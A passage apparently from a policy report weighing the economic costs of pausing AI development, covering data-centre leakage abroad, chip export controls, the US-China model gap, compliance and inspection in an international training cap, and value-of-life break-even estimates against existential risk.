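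A rate above 100% means that Johor grew for other reasons too. Even if every missing megawatt had gone there, that would explain only 57% of the state's growth. Demand for AI rose sharply in the same years, and Johor has cheap land and good connections. A manager at the property firm JLL says in TechNave's *Malaysia to double its data centre capacity by the end of 2026* that the state has "clearly grown beyond just being a spillover market". But with the AI boom, Singapore would probably have added more than 150 megawatts a year, so the missing amount could be larger than 630 megawatts. The true leakage rate could be anywhere from well under 50% to nearly 100%.

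Two years into Singapore's halt on new data centre approvals, Johor had only 10 megawatts of capacity. Singapore let companies finish sites it had already approved, and JLL lists a Google data centre that opened in August 2022 and a Meta one due in 2023. The shortage and the leakage therefore took years to appear. The US construction moratorium would also stop half-finished sites, so its effects would come sooner.

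Singapore's experience also gives no evidence on whether production returns after a halt ends, because the country never went back to unrestricted building. In 2024 the government announced at least 300 megawatts of additional data centre capacity, according to Linklaters' *Singapore announces at least 300 megawatts increase in data centre capacity*, and it chooses which operators may build. Owners of existing sites have benefited from the scarcity. Gupta reports that rents there are more than double those in Sydney or Northern Virginia.

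### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining moved faster and more completely than data centres did. Miners run specialised computers that compete to process transactions, and the winners earn new coins. In May 2021 a committee of China's cabinet called for a crackdown. Provinces closed mines within weeks, and in September the government banned mining nationwide.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that China's share of Bitcoin's computing power fell from 44% in May 2021 to zero in July. Between April and August, the American share rose from 17% to 35% and Kazakhstan's from 8% to 18%. The network lost about half its computing power by early July and had recovered by the end of the year. It would have grown without China's ban, so the leakage rate was slightly below 100%.

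The way Bitcoin pays miners made this almost inevitable. The network issues the same number of coins however many computers take part, so when the Chinese machines shut down, every remaining machine earned more. The machines were also easy to move, because they can run in a shipping container, need little besides cheap power and an internet connection, and in 2021 faced no export rules like those on AI chips.

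The move made Bitcoin mining dirtier. De Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint*, estimated that the network's electricity emitted an average of 478 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 558 grams in August 2021, an increase of 17%. Miners had lost access to hydroelectric power in south-western China and replaced it largely with American gas and Kazakh coal. Only part of the network moved, so emissions for that part must have risen by more than 80 grams per kilowatt-hour.

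These figures are uncertain because Cambridge infers locations from internet addresses, which miners can disguise. By January 2022 it estimated that China's share was back to about a fifth, so some of the Chinese mining had probably continued in secret instead of moving abroad.

AI data centres would move abroad much less than this. China's ban forced existing machines to move, whereas the US construction moratorium would affect only new data centres and leave existing ones running. Electricity is also miners' main running cost, so cheap foreign power gives them a much stronger reason to relocate than it gives AI companies.

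### Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops

The European Union stopped approving genetically modified crops in 1998. It resumed approvals in 2004, mostly for imports, but its farmers still grow only one such crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize planted mainly in Spain. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban cultivation, and more than half have. Meanwhile Europe imports around 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, largely from modified plants grown in the Americas.

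In this case, leakage means more farmland in other countries. If European fields yield less than they could, farmers elsewhere have to grow more, and some clear forest to do it. Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim (2022), in *Genetically modified crops support climate change mitigation*, estimated that emissions would fall by 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year if Europe adopted existing modified varieties of five crops. That is 7.5% of EU agricultural emissions in 2017. Most of the reduction would come from farmers in other countries clearing less land.

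The estimate comes from a model that applies yield gains measured largely in other countries, where insects and weeds may do more damage than in Europe, and assumes that every extra tonne from a European field spares land elsewhere. Two of the three authors worked at the Breakthrough Institute, which promotes technological solutions to environmental problems. Europe's farms also did not move abroad, since the continent imported soy long before genetically modified varieties existed.

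The case is still useful because the crops are almost absent from European fields two decades after the roughly six-year halt on approvals ended. A two-year moratorium on data centres would cost far more if its effects lasted as long. But Europe restricted the use of a finished product, which none of the three example pauses does.

### Where American data centres would go

In the Carnegie model, one extra year of delay moves the United States from second to fifth of the ten countries, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Malaysia was not in the model but is an obvious candidate for relocated production, because it is already building quickly.

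| Host | Why companies would go | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Shortest wait, at 22 months; officials can direct state-owned utilities | A long war with Iran could put a site's value 7.8% below an American one |
| Finland and Canada | Cheap power and cold air, which reduces cooling costs | Finland lacks transmission lines |
| India | Cheap construction; a 20-year tax holiday for foreign operators | Long-distance power lines take 30 to 36 months, and land disputes can add years |
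| Malaysia | Cheap construction and generous tax allowances | Local opposition, water shortages and an overstretched grid in Johor |

Malaysia lets companies choose between a tax allowance covering 60% to 100% of a new project's capital spending and a reduced tax rate, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, a research office that monitors Asian economies.

The Malaysian state of Johor's capacity to take more data centres is in doubt. It rejected up to 30% of new applications in 2025, mainly because of problems with planning and grid connections, according to The Business Times' *Johor data centres hit ‘time to power’ bottleneck*. Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) describes the country's first protests against a data centre and a state ban on the designs that use the most water. Data centres already use about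 24% of Johor's electricity, and Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, expects them to use 40% by 2035. S&P, the credit-rating agency, finds that new rules have raised data centres' electricity costs by 5% to 15% and their water costs by 30% to 50%, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite*.

The larger obstacle to moving production abroad is the scale of American construction. Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts would be about a quarter of Japan's average power generation, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. Only China could supply that much power as easily as the United States, and American export rules restrict the chips China can buy.

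### A leakage rate for the construction moratorium

The IEA's projections imply that data centres outside the United States will add about 53 terawatt-hours of electricity demand a year until 2030, compared with 40 in the United States. The leakage rate depends on how much faster other countries could build data centres if the United States stopped.

The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects much more growth in American data centers' electricity use. Stout, a consulting firm, reports that the laboratory's central projection is 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 176 in 2023, an average increase of about 68 a year. If that is right, a moratorium would stop more activity, and other countries could replace a smaller share of it.

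| Extra growth in other countries | Added each year | Leakage rate, IEA path | Leakage rate, Berkeley path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 5 TWh | 13% | 8% |
| 25% faster | 13 TWh | 33% | 19% |
| 50% faster | 26 TWh | 66% | 39% |

Growing 25% faster would be hard. On Epoch AI's assumptions, nearly two gigawatts of servers use 13 terawatt-hours a year. TechNave reports that Malaysia, one of the world's fastest-growing markets, expects to add about one gigawatt in 2026. Other countries would together have to add almost twice that much extra capacity every year. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* warns that shortages of gas turbines, transformers and chips are already slowing construction. JLL estimates that 57% of the world's data-centre projects ran at least three months late in 2025.

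A moratorium would ease some of those shortages, because American developers would stop buying the same equipment. Chips could go abroad within weeks, but large transformers are harder to redirect because manufacturers build them to order for a particular site.

A leakage rate of 10% to 33% therefore seems plausible for a two-year halt, though no study has measured it. If the rate were 25% and foreign grids emitted 0.55 kg per kilowatt-hour, new data centres abroad would emit about 33 million tonnes while the moratorium avoided 85 million at home. The moratorium's total emissions saving would fall from 140 million tonnes to a little over 105 million. If the data centres were built in Finland or Canada, where most electricity is low-carbon, the saving would hardly fall.

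Moving production abroad would do little to reduce the loss to American GDP. The country would still lose the construction work, and most of the chips were already imported. American companies would earn profits from data centres they owned in Johor or Abu Dhabi, which would soften the fall in their share prices, but GDP does not include those profits.

The host countries would also gain less than the full amount that moved. If a quarter of the $880 billion a year moved, foreign sites would receive $220 billion. Roughly three-quarters of that would pay for computing equipment, most of it from Taiwan and other Asian suppliers. The host countries would share the remaining $55 billion or so, for buildings and power, and would gain few permanent jobs.

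Industries that only use AI would have little reason to follow the data centres abroad, because a factory in Ohio can use a model that runs in Malaysia. The IEA estimates that proven uses of AI could help energy-intensive firms cut their energy costs by 3 to 10 percentage points, which would matter to a steelmaker competing with cheaper foreign rivals. But none of the three example pauses would take those tools away. A data-centre moratorium also would not stop anyone from building chip factories like those that leave for Malaysia in the Atlantic Council's hypothetical case, although some might lose customers.

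### Rules on where chips can go

American law can reduce leakage because the United States controls exports of the best AI chips, including many made in Taiwan. The newest rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, covers remote use. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that these rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026.

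The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit equals the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, a tiny fraction of a large data centre. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or user has its headquarters in the United States and files monthly reports.

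Because of the exemption, the rule would barely slow an American company that moved a project to Johor. It might even help the company, because data centres that can no longer serve Chinese customers would have spare capacity. The rule would reduce leakage to foreign operators, who would have to apply for licences case by case.

The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, is much stricter. Section 4 would ban exports of chips, servers and networking equipment for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to include government approval of AI products before release, protection against job losses and a way of sharing AI's profits with the public. Probably no country meets that standard today. American companies could not then equip new sites abroad, and the leakage rate could fall close to zero while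 the controls held. Production could still move through smuggling or the use of chips made without American technology.

Such a ban would make the moratorium far more expensive. Taiwanese and South Korean factories would lose orders from the rest of the world as well as from the United States, and Nvidia would lose its foreign sales. The bill also forbids companies to upgrade existing data centres, while the example moratorium allows upgrades. An estimate for the bill should therefore combine low leakage with a larger loss of output.

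### Why an international pause leaks less

Less production would move elsewhere if a pause covered more of the places it could go. A developer moved a data-centre project across the state line after it faced opposition in Memphis, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, uses the example to argue for a national halt.

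An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's AI computing power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that in 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters and China had 14%. If both paused an activity that was spread across countries in proportion to those shares, the other countries, with about 11%, would need roughly five times their existing computing power to replace half of what stopped. They would also have to buy the chips from the few companies that design and make them, and the United States and its allies could block those sales.

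Companies could also weaken the international training cap without moving work abroad. They could hide some of their chips from inspectors, or have staff work on better methods or on many smaller models below the threshold. This is not leakage in the sense used here, because the work would stay in the same country.

The company delay would not cause data centres to move abroad, because it does not restrict construction and applies to the companies wherever they train. Customers could still switch to a foreign model.

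## Judge whether foreign AI companies would take the lead

A country could keep every data centre at home and still lose AI customers to a better foreign model. Warnings that a pause would let China win the AI race usually combine three possible losses: the lead in model capability, sales of AI services, and competitiveness in industries that use AI, such as carmaking and drug development. A country can lose one of these and keep the others. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) imagines the United States having the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI in more factories, hospitals and schools.

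### Trump, Amodei and Beijing on the race

After Amodei called for slower development in September, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump also called the campaign for government action a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

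Amodei shares much of this worry. In the passages that Bauschard discusses, he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, or those projects could pull ahead. He expects Chinese developers to take safety risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, he thinks China could use a lead to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

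Amodei wants to lengthen the lead, which by his rule would allow a longer slowdown. He asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. In May Anthropic argued that such measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

Beijing rejected Amodei's AI slowdown plan within two days. China's commerce ministry called his essay proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei admits he will need China's cooperation but wants to restrict its chips and widen the American lead. The measures that would let America pause alone for longer do make a joint pause harder to negotiate. China can also retaliate, because it controls rare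 earths that American weapons makers need and American data centres contain Chinese components, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

Lifland would pause first and negotiate afterwards. He thinks a pause would show China that America is serious. In his view, America should resume only if talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as it safely can. He believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead.

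### The computing gap

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. ChinaTalk thinks the true gap is about two months longer, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a leading Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip analysts use as a unit. Epoch AI's researchers measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove and inferred how much power the chips draw. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the site has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch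 AI expects that gap to narrow but not close this decade.

ChinaTalk reports that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Between the two countries as a whole, the American lead in advanced computing clusters was about five to one in 2025. The comparison between laboratories is a better guide to whose models will be better, because a model's quality depends on the compute that one project can use. But the AI Futures Project points out that China could catch up by concentrating its chips in a single project.

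China has plenty of electricity, so chips are the main limit. Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as energy-efficient as their Chinese equivalents, so a Chinese site with the same power supply would do only 40% as much computing. Huawei also lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of it and will get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Huawei would therefore produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's own supply of this memory, it would reach only about 11%.

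Chinese companies have made up part of the difference by renting American chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models. ChinaTalk thinks the American licensing rule of November 2026, which targets those rentals, could add about six months to the American lead if the government enforces it.

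Zhipu, a Chinese laboratory, has missed the expected November release of its next model, which could slip into 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot, another laboratory, said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all access to computing abroad.

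Chinese companies may get around the US chip controls. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* mentions rentals through middlemen in Japan or Kazakhstan, and a large stock of Nvidia chips said to be in Hong Kong.

### Learning from American models

Chinese laboratories are only seven months behind with a sixteenth of the compute partly because they learn from American models. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that a sixteenfold compute advantage should give America a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months per doubling. It estimated that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

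ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following is larger, because followers also copy research ideas and buy training data cheaply once it is a few months old. But the evidence is limited, and Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the gains in its Kimi K3 model.

If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese labs could still learn from the existing ones, but they would learn less as they caught up. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down and keep its lead more easily than many people think.

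American companies are also trying to stop distillation, which complicates this argument. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If the defences keep working, the American lead should grow, but a pause would then do less to slow Chinese laboratories, which would already have lost much of the help they get from American models. The defences may fail, because resellers in China offer access through foreign accounts. Developers can also see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, even when the company hides its reasoning.

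### How long a leader could stop

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled a leader that stops while a follower carries on. The follower progresses partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Each month diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so it adds less as the follower gets closer.

A simplified version of the model measures capability in months of the leader's normal progress. Suppose the follower is six months behind and normally keeps pace, gaining 0.2 months of progress from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion each month. Diffusion therefore closes 0.8 ÷ 6, or 13%, of the gap each month. The time until the follower overtakes a leader that has stopped is:

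months until overtaken = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ = 0.133 is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u = 4 is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. The follower catches up in about 12 months, twice the original lead. A follower that made a full month of progress each month without relying on diffusion would need only six months.

Gan's model assumes the 12-month catch-up. Gan took that figure and the six-month lag from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. In the full model, where research speeds up as AI improves and compute grows, diffusion would have to account for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share. The follower is a generic rival, not an estimate of China, and the model begins when AI can already automate the engineering work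 of AI research.

The table shows how Gan's result changes if the follower depends less on diffusion. The lag is six months in every row.

| Share of follower's progress from diffusion | Speed of follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Months until it overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| 0%, with as much compute as the leader | 1.00 | 4.4 |

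Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute. At ChinaTalk's ratio of 16 to one, a Chinese laboratory would therefore do its own research a quarter as fast as the leader. That is close to the second row of the table and implies that China would overtake in nine or ten months. At the national ratio of about five to one, it would work at about 0.45 times the leader's speed and overtake in roughly seven and a half months. Both times may be too short, because they assume a six-month lag and Epoch AI's average is seven.

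A leader that slows down instead of stopping can keep its lead much longer. In the simplified example, it would never fall behind if it kept moving at 20% of its normal speed, which is how fast the follower moves through its own research. In Gan's full model, this takes less than 1% of the leader's compute, compared with the 50% it normally spends on improving capabilities. If the leader spent 0.5% of its compute on capabilities and a quarter on safety research, it would lose its lead after about 20 months.

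Government policy can also add time. Halving the rate of diffusion extends the 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter extends it to 13.5. Amodei proposes slowing both through limits on distillation and chips.

### Sales of AI services

American companies could keep the best models and still lose sales. Many Chinese laboratories release open-weight models, meaning they publish the numbers set during training so that anyone can download and run the model. Their services are also cheap. In July 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.435 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to its V4 Pro model and $0.87 per million the model wrote, according to *Bajo tierra, en cuevas, y entrenando también inteligencia artificial* in the Spanish outlet OKDIARIO. OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A job with 10 million tokens in and two million out would cost about $6 with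 DeepSeek and $110 with OpenAI. The two models are not equally capable, and OpenAI's customers were paying the difference for quality and other advantages.

Some American firms have already switched to Chinese models. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs found that firms choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. Since this happened without a pause, a scenario without a pause should include more American firms switching.

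Pausing frontier development would probably speed up the switch. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Customers pay extra for the newest models because they are better. If those models stopped improving, open models would get closer, and American companies would have to cut prices or compete on reliability, security and software.

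Those lost sales would not all go to Chinese companies. Suppose an American retailer pays an American AI company $100,000 a year. After a freeze, a Chinese open-weight model does the same job, and an American cloud company runs it for $20,000. The AI company loses $100,000, the retailer saves $80,000 and the cloud company earns $20,000. The AI company's shareholders are worse off, but the country's income is roughly unchanged and the Chinese developer earns nothing. If the retailer were German, the $80,000 saving would go to Germany and American exports would fall by $80,000.

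Chinese laboratories would also struggle to take over the business, because a chip shortage limits how many customers they can serve. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai (Zhipu) are unprofitable and need a steady flow of new models to raise money.

### Industries that use AI

A training pause would do little to make American manufacturers less competitive, because they and their foreign rivals could still use the same existing models. Suppose today's AI cuts a carmaker's costs by 3% and the next model would cut them by 4%. If nobody trains the next model, carmakers in Michigan and Shenzhen both stay at 3%, so neither gains an advantage over the other.

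If a Chinese company released a better model while American companies paused, the carmaker in Shenzhen could gain a one-point advantage until the Michigan firm adopted the same model. That might take only a few weeks if the weights were open. The advantage would last longer if the developer kept the model for Chinese customers or if American law forbade its use. The House chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If such a rule were in force during a pause, defence suppliers and power companies could be left with older tools than their foreign competitors.

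A ban on using AI would be much more harmful. The Michigan firm would lose its whole 3% saving while the Shenzhen firm kept it, a gap that could exceed the profit margin in a competitive industry. Italian programmers were in this position in 2023, when they lost ChatGPT while French programmers kept it.

China's experience since the November chip rule offers a rough test. Chinese laboratories are short of compute for training, but firms that build AI into their products have barely noticed, according to Jia Zijian, the founder of an education technology company, in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Jia said that very few of these firms train their own models, and those that do don't need the best chips. This is one founder's impression from soon after the rule took effect, and a shortage lasting years might affect these firms more.

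How quickly firms adopt AI may matter more than who trains the best model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that China's "AI Plus" programme aims to put AI into manufacturing, health care and scientific research. He also said that Chinese models lagged by several months or more. If Chinese factories use existing models more widely than American factories do, they will gain an advantage with or without a pause.

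Some industries depend more directly on the most advanced AI models. A software company or a drug developer might win customers because it had access to a better model a few months before its rivals. Even a short foreign lead would be costly for these firms.

### The company delay and the construction moratorium

The leading American companies would probably keep their lead in models after a six-month delay. In the simplified example, even a complete halt would shrink a six-month lead to about two months, because the follower's progress slows as it gets closer. Once the leaders resumed at normal speed, their lead would recover to about four months after half a year and five after a year. But the delay would not be a complete halt, and on Lifland's estimate, scaled up to six months, the companies would lose only nine to 13 days of progress.

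American companies could still lose the lead if they started only four months ahead, the smallest gap Epoch AI has recorded, and Chinese laboratories could match the normal American pace without help from American models. China would then catch up in about four months if American progress stopped completely. That combination is unlikely given the difference in compute.

Sales are more at risk. By the same arithmetic, a complete six-month halt would reduce the four-month gap between open and closed models to about two weeks. Some customers would switch to the cheaper service, and some of them would stay with it afterwards. The gap would probably stay larger than two weeks, because the delay allows work on existing models to continue.

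The construction moratorium would let training continue but stop the growth of American compute. If American laboratories' compute stayed the same for two years while that of Chinese laboratories doubled each year, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from 16 to four. The 13-month lead that the Institute for Progress derives from compute would then fall to about 6.5 months, before any distillation. The doubling rate is hypothetical, and American laboratories could reduce the effect by installing better chips in existing buildings or renting capacity abroad. But a moratorium without strict chip controls could reduce the American lead more than a short delay in training would.

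### The international training cap

If everyone complied, the training cap would stop any country from overtaking the United States, but it would let Chinese companies catch up, because laboratories behind the frontier could keep training until they reached it. On the estimates above, Chinese models would match American ones in roughly nine to 12 months, and the United States would have no lead until the cap ended. In the simplified example, the American lead would return to almost five months within a year of the cap's end if American companies still had their advantage in compute.

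If foreign models matched American ones, AI prices would also be lower for the rest of the two years. American companies would have more chips to serve customers, but they could no longer charge extra for a more capable model. Industries that use AI would benefit in every country.

The larger danger is that a country cheats. Gan also modelled an agreement in which both countries stop making their models more capable. Such a pause can last longer than 12 months because the gap between the countries stays fixed. But Gan assumes that both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months, so the later a country starts to cheat, the faster it progresses. A follower that cheated from the start would need 12 months to overtake the leader, compared with 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two.

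As the time a cheat would need to overtake shrinks, inspectors have to find cheating sooner, and inspection costs more. Gan assigned values to survival, control over AI and the costs of development, then calculated how much each country would pay for inspections. With those values, the agreement is worth keeping as long as a cheat would need at least 6.9 months to overtake. In a three-year pause, that remains true until about month 19. Halving the cost of inspections extends this to month 32, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan says no evidence supports the values given to survival and control, so the dates are only illustrations.

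A fixed end date helps. In a two-year freeze, a follower that began cheating before about month 16 would need more than 6.9 months to overtake the leader, and one that began later would not overtake before the freeze ended. Gan's example would therefore hold for the full two years.

The training cap is harder to police than that freeze because it lets the follower catch up, after which any country that cheats is immediately ahead. Suppose a country needs a secret lead equal to the progress a leader at full speed would make in the first 12 months of the pause to gain a decisive advantage. By about month 12, a cheating country could make that much progress in less than 6.9 months, and until about month 19 it would have time to finish before the cap ended. During those seven months, in Gan's example, the necessary inspections would cost more than the agreement was worth to the countries. Halving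 the cost of inspections would remove the problem.

Negotiators could avoid it by freezing each country at its own level, which would preserve the American lead. But China would then have to agree to stay behind, and its response to Amodei's essay suggests it would refuse.

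## Weigh the costs against the risk a pause might reduce

A pause that costs money can still be worthwhile if it makes people less likely to die. Economists compare the cost with the reduction in risk using the value of a statistical life, which they infer from how much money people give up for small reductions in their risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million and, on average, save one life. US agencies use figures of about $10 million or more when they write safety rules.

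Dividing the cost of a pause by that value gives the smallest cut in risk that would justify it:

break-even cut in the risk of death = cost per person ÷ value of a life

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million and uses a GDP of about $85,000 per person. With those figures, a pause that cost 1% of a year's GDP would cost each person $850, and it would break even if it lowered everyone's chance of dying by 0.0085 percentage points, or about 1 in 12,000. In the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario, delaying all of AI's gains by a year would cost 8.3% of GDP, and breaking even would require a reduction of 0.07 points, or 1 in 1,400. With today's GDP of $94,000 per person, the two required reductions rise to about 0.009 and 0.08 points.

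The table applies the formula to the three example pauses. Each cost combines lost investment with the growth still delayed after catch-up. It leaves out the fall in household spending, because including it would count some of the lost growth twice.

| Pause | Cost per American, substantial scenario | Break-even cut, modest | Break-even cut, substantial | Break-even cut, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
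| Company delay | $64 to $200 | up to 0.0004 points | 0.0006 to 0.002 | 0.003 to 0.009 |
| International training cap | $1,900 to $5,900 | 0.002 to 0.014 | 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.14 to 0.27 |
| US construction moratorium | $5,700 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

In the modest scenario, the cap must cut risk by more to break even, between 0.01 and 0.035 points, if we count the fall in household spending instead of the delayed growth.

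These cuts are small compared with the risks many experts estimate. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably permanent) was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk is 5%, the training cap would have to remove at most about 1.2% of it to break even in the substantial scenario. If the risk is 0.1%, the cap might have to remove more than half of it.

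### Jones's case for spending 5% of GDP a year

Jones asks how much a country should spend to make AI safer, whether or not it pauses development. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, that could justify spending about 5% of GDP every year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones treats the comparison cautiously because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

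The best amount to spend on safety depends on how large the risk is and how much spending reduces it. In Jones's central case, the risk is 1%, safety measures can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In the central case, for example, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.1% makes it best to spend nothing.

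Five percent of today's GDP is about $1.6 trillion a year, which exceeds the yearly cost of all three example pauses in the substantial scenario. A pause may still not be the best use of the money, because a government could fund safety research directly. If $300 billion of research removed more risk than a $2 trillion moratorium, the moratorium would be a poor choice even though it passed the break-even test.

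### Applying the value of a life to very large risks

The $10 million figure comes from choices about small risks and becomes unreliable for large ones. Multiplying it by a 50% chance of death implies that an average person would pay $5 million to be safe, which few people have. Each additional dollar a person gives up also hurts more than the last. Under Jones's simple approximation, which ignores this, the recommended spending is 40% of GDP in the central case, compared with 15.8% in the full model. The formula is more reliable for the break-even table, where the cuts are all below 0.3 points.

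Adding up individual deaths also leaves out the people who would never be born if everyone died. Jones's central case gives them no weight. When Jones counts as many future people as are alive today, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for much faster growth. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), a planner acting for humanity chooses whether to build transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75% a year forever. With it, growth could reach 30% a year, but there is a chance that everyone dies at once. The planner builds the AI only if that chance is below:

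1 − (value of the future without the AI ÷ value of the future if the AI is safe)

With growth of 30%, a discount rate of 3% and what Growiec and Prettner consider a realistic degree of risk aversion, the threshold is 0.28%. (Their table gives 0.0028, which the sentence beside it misprints as 0.0028%.) The result depends heavily on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Above 1, satisfaction approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

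| Risk aversion | 1% discount rate | 3% discount rate | 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

At a risk aversion of 0.7 and a 3% discount rate, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. At a risk aversion of 1, a lower discount rate makes the planner accept more risk of immediate extinction, because the gains from growth lie mostly in the future. But if extinction is certain and comes later, a lower discount rate makes the planner more cautious. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and growth of 30%, the planner would build the AI only if extinction came at least 196 years later at a 3% discount rate, or 613 years later at 1%.

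Much of the caution in these thresholds comes from how the model scales consumption. The published figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value in the model. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes one year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones's $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption for someone with 40 years left, or 4.5 years of consumption for each year of life. Rescaling the model to match Jones, with nothing else changed, would raise the 0.28% threshold to about 20% and change the 3% column to 65%, 20% and 10%.

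The 0.28% figure therefore only weakly supports never building transformative AI. A pause also gives up much less growth than a permanent ban. Growiec and Prettner's main recommendation, that the world spend far more on AI safety, is easier to defend because safety spending can reduce the risk without giving up the growth.

They also point out that the decision will probably fall to a few political leaders and chief executives, whose careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for risk.

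### Waiting to learn about irreversible harm

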